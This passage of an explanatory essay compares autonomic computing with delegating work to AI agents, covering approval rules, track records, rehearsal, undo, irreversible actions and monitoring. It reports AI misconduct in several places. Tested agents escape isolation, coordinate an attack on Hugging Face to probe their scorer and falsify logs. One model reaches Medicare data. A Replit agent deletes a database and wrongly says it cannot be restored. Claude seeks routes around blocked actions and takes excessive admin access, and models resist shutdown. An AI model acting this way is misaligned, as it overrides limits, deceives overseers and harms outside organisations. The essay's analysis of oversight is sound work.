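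The rules failed mainly because most of them just prompted the participant to decide. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Yan's data don't show why this group approved more than the others did when asked about the same actions. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but that is a guess. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

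Parts of the study's design were unfair to the policies. Its four categories were very coarse, so a "never" rule on spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride the user had requested. Yan also recruited more people for the rules group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. The day was simulated, so no real money or messages were at risk.

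Coarse categories don't explain everything, though. Every action that read private information was excessive, so a "never" rule for that category would have stopped them all without blocking any appropriate ones. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known when they wrote the rules that all of these actions would be excessive, and "ask" must have seemed prudent.

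Autonomic computing did not let administrators approve each action instead of setting limits. A program executed their policies, so the policies had to be definite, and an autonomic manager that had to consult someone before adding each server would have been of little use in a Saturday rush. The shop's owner can write "ask me before you spend anything" and believe that she has set a limit, but the instruction only means that she will be prompted repeatedly during the weekend of the wedding.

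## Do rehearsal and a good record show what an agent will do next?

The owner could let the agent practise on a copy of the site, watch it for a few weekends, and switch the prompts off once it has done well. This follows the second and third lessons of autonomic computing, which were to delegate gradually, starting with advice, and to rehearse changes on copies of the system.

Both lessons treat past behaviour as a guide to future behaviour. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, people hand over control to the systems step by step as "our faith in them grows", but Kephart and Chess didn't explain what should justify that faith. In *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!*, a 2005 position paper with no data, Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues described trust as a relationship "based on prior experiences and fulfilled expectations". They expected trust in an autonomic system to be hard to build, because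 the system acts on standing policies, often long after someone wrote them, so a user can't easily match an action to a command. They compared the system to a subordinate with standing orders and a lot of leeway. They thought people could trust such a subordinate, however skilled, only if it knew its limits and asked for help.

### How the administrators rehearsed

The administrators whom Barrett and colleagues filmed practised on several kinds of server. At one site, sandbox servers held no data and people could try anything on them. Test servers held sample data and applications, and staging servers were exact replicas of the production servers that customers used. A change typically went through each kind before it reached production. Administrators used rehearsals to check that the commands were right, to practise solving problems, and to time the steps, because the maintenance window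 for the real change was short.

The missing semicolon that wasted over an hour was in a script for one of these rehearsals. Christine, a database administrator, had to move some tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike had notes and scripts from the last time. They edited the scripts by hand to change the server names as they went from server to server, and one of these edits, made before the final rehearsal, deleted a semicolon. They stopped the faulty script partway, but some of its commands had already run. They then spent a long time trying to delete a table that the script had never created.

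The rehearsal worked, in that the mistake happened on a test server. But somebody had changed the script between the run that passed and the run that failed. A rehearsal predicts the real run only if the action, the program that carries it out and the conditions all stay the same. Administrators could get fairly close to this with scripts that repeated the same commands and staging servers that matched production. The shop's autonomic manager gets close too, because its program and its four actions don't change from one weekend to the next.

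### What 300 clean jobs prove

If the agent has finished 300 jobs without a serious mistake, its owner can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. Dividing 3 by the number of clean jobs gives the approximate limit, so getting it down to one failure in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean jobs.

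If she starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after r clean jobs the chance that the next m are all clean is (r + 1) / (r + m + 1). After 300 clean jobs, she can be 91 percent sure that the next 30 will all be clean, but only 50 percent sure that the next 300 will be.

It also matters whether she counts commands or weekends. If the agent runs a hundred commands in a weekend, 300 clean commands cover only three weekends. At a failure rate of 1 percent per command, the next weekend would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

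All of these sums assume that the mix of work, the agent and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1 percent of routine jobs, such as shrinking photos, and in 20 percent of jobs that change the customer database. If the first 300 jobs are all routine, there is a 74 percent chance that the record is clean. If a tenth of next month's jobs then involve the database, the failure rate will be just over 2 percent, twice the limit she correctly worked out from the routine jobs.

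### New work, new models, new tools

The mix of work does change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Operating software, including deployment and configuration, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20 percent. Claude sorted the sessions into these categories. The users also changed over the period, so any one person's mix may have shifted less.

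If the owner's 300 jobs had the October mix, about 42 of them would have involved operating software, the kind of work most likely to take her site down. For that work alone, 42 clean jobs put the limit at about 7 percent. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are rarer still. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that they made up only 0.8 percent of tool calls. At that rate, 300 clean tool calls would typically include two or three irreversible ones, far too few to set a useful limit.

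Model updates raise a different problem, because the agent's record then comes from a different program. Kephart and Chess sensibly proposed removing old components only after the new ones had been shown to work. But an agent's user may get a new model just because the developer changed the default. The new model is probably better on average, but it may not be better at every job the old one did well.

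Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty with software updates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work that applies a car's safe record to its updated software by assuming that the update was an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for a small repair to software that engineers understand, but much harder to justify when a developer replaces the whole model.

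Giving an agent a new tool, or moving it from a test site to a live one, changes its surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting should count in another. Its example starts with 80 percent confidence in the car. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4 percent if the car has no earlier record, and about 89.9 percent if it has 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. More old scenarios would add almost nothing, so further growth would come mostly from new ones. The new setting was also milder than the old one, with adverse conditions in 9 percent of scenarios instead of 14. An owner who gives an agent her email password or access to the live database is moving it to a harsher setting.

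### Delegating in small steps

Aviation has a form of gradual delegation based on statistical evidence. An airliner type may make 100 million flights or more, but flight tests before certification may number only about a thousand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators need enough confidence for the first six months of a small fleet, not for the type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, they count as evidence for the next six months with more aircraft.

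Besides the flights, this argument needs a prior judgement that the software probably has no faults at all, based on how engineers built and checked it. Nobody could say that of a language model. The owner has only the agent's record, so the formula above suggests something like 30 more jobs after 300 clean ones, not a whole season.

She would also do better to delegate one kind of work at a time. After 300 clean jobs on photos, the agent could handle photos without asking and still need approval for the database. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes how an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than a consequence of its capability. Kaminski and colleagues proposed a way to extend autonomy in small steps. After a person has dealt with a problem, they can widen the conditions under which the system may take the same action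 by itself, and every later message about that rule lets them restrict or cancel it. Kaminski and colleagues expected the rules to pile up and contradict one another. With coding agents, the more common problem seems to be a single rule that covers everything.

### The same request twice

Even when nothing changes, an agent may handle the same request differently each time. *Capable but Unreliable*, a 2026 paper on why agents fail, explains that a model chooses its output partly at random, so its sequence of tool calls for a task can vary between runs. The paper found 515 pairs of a model and a task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. The model's ability and the task's difficulty were the same in every run of a pair, so neither explains the difference.

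Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of 15 models on two benchmarks. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, which suits an operator because she can keep that task for herself. They also tested small changes in the surroundings, such as rewording the request or renaming a tool's inputs. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose while reliability improved only slightly. Developers have since released stronger models, but the finding is still a reason not to infer reliability from a benchmark's accuracy score.

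One successful rehearsal therefore proves little. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time will probably pass it, but still has a 10 percent chance of failing the real job. Repeated rehearsals help, since such an agent passes eight in a row only 43 percent of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates how much uncertainty remains after repeated runs, and notes that the results apply to production only as far as the test resembles it.

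Somebody also has to decide whether each rehearsal went well. Huo and Pan (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list several reasons why this is hard, including that testers have no reliable way to check whether an answer is right and no measure of when they have tested enough. The shop's manager treated 80 cases as enough. Huo and Pan want testers to examine the recorded steps as well as the outcome, because many failures show up only in the steps. For example, an agent might make the copy of the shop fast but leave the customer list in a public folder along the way.

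The owner can avoid much of this by rehearsing the agent's work instead of the agent. The agent can write a script on the copy of the site, the owner can test it there, and the same script can then run on the live site. This puts the owner in the same position as the administrators, provided nobody edits the script in between. But a fixed script can't respond if Saturday's traffic differs from the rehearsal. Some jobs also have no copy to practise on. For example, the agent can't rehearse asking the cloud company for a discount without sending the email or pretending to.

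### What people do as they gain experience

Few people count the jobs an agent completes without problems. The best data on how they do hand over control comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which drew on two sources. One was individual tool calls from the many companies that connect their own software to Claude. These calls cover a wide range of uses but don't show whole sessions. The other source, which the figures on trust come from, was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish.

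The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users.

Anthropic reads this as people moving from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people have learned from the record and now put their attention where it is useful. Anthropic points out that software suits this kind of supervision because people can test and review code before they release it.

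The other reading is that people get tired of prompts and switch them off out of habit, whatever the agent's record. Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue, and wrote in August 2026 that manual review "can become habitual". The testers it hired also rejected fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summed up the study as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. At a rate of 9 percent, users still don't intervene in 91 of every 100 turns.

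Several details of the study make the choice harder:

- To reach 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study on 18 February, a new user needed about five sessions a day. These are very heavy users, who may have been more relaxed about prompts from the start.
- Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a mistake. In 17 percent of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14 percent, people had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves.
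- A person who sees a prompt can refuse there and has less need to interrupt, so switching prompts off could raise interruptions even if people paid no more attention than before.
- Human involvement was lower on complex work. Some form of it appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

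Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging evidence about the agent. But Anthropic treats fewer interventions by its staff as a sign of well-placed trust, and more interruptions by its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right because the measures differ, but neither count alone shows whether people stepped in at the right moments.

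The rate at which users interrupt an agent does not show how many harmful actions they catch. Suppose that 10 turns in every 1,000 contain a harmful action, and that users interrupt 90 of the 1,000. If they interrupt out of impatience, they will catch about one of the 10, but if they watch well, they might catch eight or nine. The interruption rate is 9 percent in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which turns were harmful, perhaps by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in real projects.

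They could also check whether people turn prompts back on after a failure, when they start an unfamiliar kind of work, or when the model changes. People who rely on the record should do so, whereas people acting from habit would probably carry on as before. Some of the data for this may already exist. Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The conversations date from April and May 2026, a period chosen to include a model release so that METR could compare use before and after it. Repeating the original measurement would be harder now because an automatic reviewer has replaced most prompts by default since August, so a user who works without them may not have chosen to.

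The study also claims that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure also measures capability at a 50% success rate, which is a poor reason to leave a live website unattended.

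### Tests that reached real organisations

Rehearsal can mislead because the copy may not resemble the real system. In 2026, some tests had a more basic problem, which was that agents escaped from the test environment.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings in August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, after two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its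 models had reached real organisations during evaluations.

In 2004, administrators could try anything on a sandbox server because any problems would stay there. This held for Christine and Mike, who had no reason to leave their test server, but an agent pursuing a goal may find a reason to leave. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

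The agents also knew they were in a test. According to METR, their written reasoning covered how the automatic scorer would judge them, and the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

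A model that can recognise a test can, in principle, behave differently in one. METR didn't compare the agents' conduct in tests with their conduct in ordinary work, so its report doesn't show how often this happens. Still, the possibility makes a clean rehearsal weaker evidence of what an agent will do, a problem that didn't arise with scripts. Bad behaviour on the copy of the shop is still a good reason to keep the agent away from the real one.

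The arithmetic about 300 clean jobs also assumes that the jobs are independent, but the agents in this incident influenced one another. Some even took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing the agents one at a time, however often, would not have revealed what hundreds of them would do together. Kephart and Chess anticipated a mild version of this problem when they wrote that testing several coordinated autonomic elements would be even harder than testing one.

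The shop is very different from this setting. OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into software, and one of the models was an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that joined the attack were at most a few percent. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account, although METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her own account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

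As an ordinary precaution, the owner should make sure that the copy of the site where the agent practises has no real customer records, no passwords for the live shop and no connection to it.

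## Can an operator still stop an agent and undo its work?

If the agent does something wrong on the live site, the owner has to override it. The fifth lesson of autonomic computing was to keep changes reversible and manual control available. That lesson covers several kinds of override, which are easiest to tell apart in the example of the shop's autonomic manager.

Suppose that on Saturday the sensor that measures page speed breaks and reports 0.2 seconds whatever happens. The policy rewards the manager for using few servers as long as pages load fast, so it removes one server after another while customers wait. The administrator can respond in four ways:

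- Pause the manager. The remaining servers keep running, but nothing adjusts the site to its traffic any more.
- Take manual control and start servers herself.
- Change the policy, for example by setting a minimum of eight servers on Saturdays.
- Undo the changes, which returns the site to the eight servers it had before the sensor broke.

The operator has to pause the manager before she starts a server by hand or undoes its changes. Otherwise the manager will reverse her work in the next loop, because the sensor still shows a fast site. Once she has paused it, somebody has to watch the traffic until she can restart the manager with a new policy, and to write a good one she has to know what went wrong.

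### An outage that the automation could not repair

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to use most of these overrides in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption in its Northern Virginia region lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. It started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by its name, which the domain name system (DNS) turns into network addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS automated their upkeep.

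The automation has two parts. A program called the Planner monitors the machines that receive traffic and writes plans for sharing it among them. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the updates continue if one copy fails. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, this sequence followed:

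1. One Enactor ran unusually slowly, and its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and started to delete old plans.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan on the main record with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the live one, and this removed every address from the record.

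The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan. The automation could do very little besides write, apply and delete plans. AWS had designed it to recover from a wide range of problems, but people had to repair this one by hand. They identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and restored all the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

Part of the delay came from the engineers' own tools. AWS reports that temporary fixes at 1:15 a.m. repaired "key internal tooling", which unblocked the rest of the recovery. An override is of little use if it depends on the system that has failed. The shop's owner would have the same problem if her only way into the cloud account were a password that the agent could change.

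The repair of DynamoDB exposed a second failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and its attempts to reconnect timed out. The engineers had no established procedure for this. After several attempts at a fix, they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. They had to improvise while controlling the system manually, as Bainbridge worried operators would.

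Later that morning, the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began taking working capacity out of service. Their automatic health checks kept failing because the network settings of new servers had not yet arrived. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy capacity came back. They switched it on again four and a half hours later.

AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised a policy change that would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in such a failure. These overrides worked, though slowly, on automation that had few possible actions and whose engineers were on hand. The engineers could restore the records, but they could not help callers who had already heard a busy tone because a company's phone service ran on AWS.

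### Undo for an e-mail server

When Barrett and colleagues asked for systems that let administrators undo changes quickly, they cited a tool built at the University of California, Berkeley. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, start with a mistake an e-mail administrator might make. She sets up a spam filter wrongly, and it throws away good mail for hours. Restoring last night's backup would remove the faulty filter, but it would also lose today's mail.

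Their tool works in three steps. Rewind returns the whole machine, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake. In the repair step, the operator changes whatever she likes, in this case the filter. Replay then repeats everything users and outside senders have done since the snapshot, this time on the repaired system.

Replay is possible because a program sits between the users and the mail server and records each request as one of 13 kinds, such as delivering a message or copying one. It records what the user asked for, not what the server did, so a faulty server can't corrupt the record. On a server with 10,000 accounts, rewinding took just under ten minutes, and replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as peak traffic. Undoing half an hour of mistakes at peak load would therefore take about 33 minutes. One 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of records.

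Undoing a mistake is harder once people outside the system have seen its effects. If the repaired filter removes a message that a user has already read, the tool leaves a note in the mailbox explaining the disappearance. If the server wrongly rejected a message and told the sender, the tool doesn't deliver it during replay, because the sender may have acted on the rejection. Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final rejection, typically by four hours. The sender gets a provisional notice immediately, and the operator can correct a mistake before the rejection becomes final. They did not try to unsend e-mail already sent over the internet.

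The 2003 paper measured speed and storage, which don't show whether the tool makes operators more reliable. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) evaluated it with human participants and reported benefits as well as behaviour that needed improvement.

The shop's manager hardly needs such a tool. Its four actions come in opposite pairs, so an administrator can exactly reverse every change it makes. The only thing the administrator can't undo is the loss of customers who gave up on a slow page.

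### The same overrides on an agent

Suppose the owner sees on her phone on Saturday that the agent is moving the site to a cheaper type of server. She can press the stop button, which ends the agent's cycle. But a program the agent started earlier, such as a script that shuts down idle servers every night, may keep running.

Where the agent stops also matters. A paused manager leaves the site in one of 20 configurations, all of which the administrator knows. An agent stopped mid-task may have switched off the old servers but not yet started the new ones. Christine and Mike, the administrators who lost a semicolon, had a smaller version of this problem when they stopped their script partway.

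Manual control is harder too. The operators Bainbridge described were out of practice, but they had trained on the plant they ran. The owner would take over a site whose servers and code have changed since she last looked at them, and she may never have configured a server.

To change the policy, the operator types a new instruction, which the agent has to interpret as it did the old one. She can also delete the misleading part of the conversation and let the agent continue from an earlier point. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting the text, but it can roll back the agent's changes to the world only if the particular action allows it. If she rolls back only the text, the agent loses its record of the e-mail it sent to the cloud company and may send it again.

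*POLAR* (2026) summarises several tools that researchers have built for undoing an agent's work. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for every step when it constructs a workflow, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS divides the work into bounded groups of actions. A separate undo agent lists what the system has done and reverses a group if a measure of severity gets worse. A compensating action can stop a server that the agent started, but for the e-mail to the cloud company, the best available is another e-mail asking it to ignore the first.

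Tools for undoing an agent's work are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on the memory and state of long-running agents, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct an agent's stored facts. Even fewer systems can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

Ordinary backups can undo an agent's damage when the damage stays inside the operator's systems. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building apps, had deleted his live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked because a copy of the data had survived the deletion. Replit then began to separate test databases from live ones. At PocketOS, the agent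 reportedly deleted the backups as well.

### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an action is the lightest override, and it leaves the goal in place. If the administrator rejects the manager's recommendation to add a seventh server, the pages are still slow, and the next loop will produce another recommendation. The manager's only other remedy is to serve text-only pages. An agent has many other remedies, and some may be worse than the action the owner refused.

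Anthropic describes a case from inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Nobody had refused anything before that point, but the failed upload had the same effect as a refusal because it ruled out one way of uploading the report and left the task unfinished.

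The reviewer blocked two other actions at Anthropic that went far beyond what the task seemed to need. In one case, during a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the other case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

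In all three cases, Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user. Anthropic chose these examples to show its reviewer working, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent gets around a refusal. That rate matters because refusals are fairly common. At Gusto, a software company that uses the reviewer, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action.

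IBM researchers Chess, Palmer and White recognized the danger in 2003. Their paper, *Security in an autonomic computing environment*, compares two attacks that steal information. In the first, the attacker hides code that e-mails the information to a certain address, and the leak stops if that address stops working. In the second, the attacker adds a policy that requires an autonomic system to deliver the information. The system would then use "every resource at its disposal" to comply, and would look for another route when one failed.

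Autonomic computing researchers proposed cutting the affected part of a system off from the network, or isolating it by changing higher-level policies. That suits a system whose goals are entries in a database, because an administrator can find the bad entry and delete it. An agent's goal may come from the request, a project file and something it read on the web. The owner can't always tell which of these to correct, so it is safer to withdraw the goal explicitly ("leave the report where it is and stop trying to upload it") than to only refuse one action. In some laboratory experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a reason to put the stop control somewhere the model can't reach.

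### What nobody can take back

In its February study, Anthropic rated 0.8 percent of the 998,481 sampled tool calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. If the shop's agent were typical and ran a hundred commands in a weekend, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 55 percent. This estimate treats the calls as independent, but irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

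The estimate can also miss irreversible harm that several calls cause together, because Claude rated each call by itself. Suppose an agent copies the customer list into a new folder and later makes that folder public. Each call looks reversible on its own, but if a stranger downloads the list before someone makes the folder private again, nobody can undo that.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a stricter definition. An action is exactly reversible only if all of these conditions hold:

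- Somebody has recorded the previous state in full.
- The person or agent who acted can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Replit's restore function met the first two conditions for Lemkin's database. An e-mail to the cloud company fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, and a backup cannot undo that.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of these, 333 only read information. They put 115 of the 203 that change something (57 percent) in the least reversible class, which includes every tool that sends content to outsiders. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8 percent, which is based on how often agents use tools rather than on how many are available.

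The labels are unreliable, however. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 matched the draft. In 67 of the 73 that differed, the reviewed label was more pessimistic. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had put in the class for exact restoration, and the review put only two there. Such disagreement about what an agent can undo makes it hard to give an operator the advance warning that Barrett and colleagues wanted.

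Their experiments also show that undoing an agent's changes can destroy other people's work. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then edits it too, restoring the saved copy removes both edits. A method that merges the versions kept the colleague's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not proceed when they overlapped. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Brown and Patterson's replay step was meant to prevent this kind of loss, but it depends on a program that records every request, and a shop's files and cloud settings usually have no such program in front of them.

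### Nobody was watching

An operator can't stop an agent without knowing that something is wrong. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation gained access to non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by e-mail to a publicly listed address. OpenAI said that the model had been searching for answers and had not reached personal health records.

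By August there was nothing left to stop, and the system's owner had not noticed the breach either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it should have told the agency sooner.

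Finding such cases afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data, using roughly 7,000 processors. By then, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

OpenAI has responded by trying to notice hacks sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it isn't meant to. This let OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which is much better than twelve weeks, although the alarm evidently did not prevent the hack.

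This kind of alarm is also easiest to build for a test, where the model should have little or no outside contact. The shop's agent is supposed to use the internet to read price lists and change servers, so an alarm would have to distinguish acceptable connections from unacceptable ones.

Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of the tool calls in its sample had a human in the loop in some way, and that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard. These figures, which again come from Claude's reading of single calls, show that a person had a role somewhere in the process, but not whether that person was watching when it mattered. The shop owner who set up the agent on Friday and then went to a wedding might well count as a human in the loop.

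### Cutting off access

The owner's most dependable way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into her accounts. Once she cancels the key to the cloud account, every command that needs it fails, whatever the model produces next. Missing access halts agents in practice. In Anthropic's data, when Claude Code stopped by itself, 12 percent of the time it was to ask for missing credentials or access.

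But revoking keys doesn't stop programs already running elsewhere or bring back anything the agent has sent, and it can leave a half-finished change that the agent can no longer complete. The owner also has to know which keys exist, and an agent could create new ones if it has a role with full administrative control, like the one Claude chose for the billing request. The failed upload inside Anthropic shows that an agent blocked from doing something one way may try another.

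The owner can also revoke only what she controls. Chess and colleagues pointed out that owners potentially have full control within their own administrative domain, meaning the systems they run, but much less over anyone else's. If the agent has posted the customer list on a public site, the owner can cancel the agent's keys but will still have to ask the site to take the list down.

An alternative is to watch sequences of actions and step in before the last one. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that does this to prevent data leaks. Once an agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible and asks for approval, unless the owner has listed the destination as safe. They ran it over recordings of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the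 guard would have asked for approval before that action. A simpler rule, based on whether each call reads or writes, would have done so in 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. The guard's last step is also only to ask a person, who may well approve the action, as people in Yan's study often did, and the recordings can't show what that person would have answered. When the owner is away from her desk, a guard that refuses until she returns would be safer than one that asks.

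The law requires less than this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can disregard or reverse an output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that tunes a shop's website would normally fall into neither group.

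The requirement of a safe state is the hardest part for an agent to meet. Each of the manager's 20 configurations is at least a working website, so its maker could meet the requirement with a switch. An agent's maker can't list all the states in which a user might press the button. The maker could have the agent work in small steps that each leave the site running, or start the new servers before it switches off the old ones, as a careful administrator would. A stop button also needs a person to press it, so from the time the pages slow down on Saturday until the owner next looks at her phone, the only limits on the agent are the ones she set on Friday.

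## Can an agent explain what it did and why?

When the owner looks at her phone, she has to work out what happened while she was away. The sixth lesson of autonomic computing was to let the operator find out what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Barrett and colleagues noted that automation tends to make this harder. Designers hide the details of an automated job because they assume the operator no longer needs them, but she needs them quickly when something breaks.

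Even an expert can get the answer to "what is it doing?" wrong. Barrett and colleagues retell the case of an operator who reformatted a disk that held a database backup, believing a second backup existed. The second backup had failed long before, and nobody had repaired it. The main database crashed during the reformatting, with significant loss of data.

### When the explanation is the calculation

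For the shop's autonomic manager, the administrator can read all three answers off its records. At noon on Saturday they might look like this:

- What is it doing? It is running eight servers with full pages.
- Why? That configuration scored 60 under the policy, and the next best, five servers with text-only pages, scored 55.
- What will it do next? If traffic falls far enough for seven servers to cope, seven will score 65, and the manager will remove one.

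She can also work out what would have changed the decision. The policy charges $20 an hour for text-only pages, and the manager would have switched to them at any charge below $15.

This explanation is a record of the computation that produced the action. Anyone who repeats the sum gets the same result, so the stated reason and the real reason can't differ. The decision can still be bad even though the explanation is true. An administrator who read that the manager was removing servers because pages loaded in 0.2 seconds would quickly suspect the broken sensor. The record also doesn't show where the $20 in the policy came from, which only the person who typed it knows.

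### Managers that learn

In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues argued that systems that adapt themselves can surprise even their developers, and should therefore explain their behaviour. The need for explanation grew when researchers began building managers that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour those that bring more reward. For every situation S and action A, it estimates Q(S, A), the total reward it can expect from then on, and it usually picks the action with the highest Q.

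That resembles the shop's scores, except that a neural network computes Q from many learned numbers. Saying that the agent chose an action because it had the highest Q is true, but it explains almost nothing.

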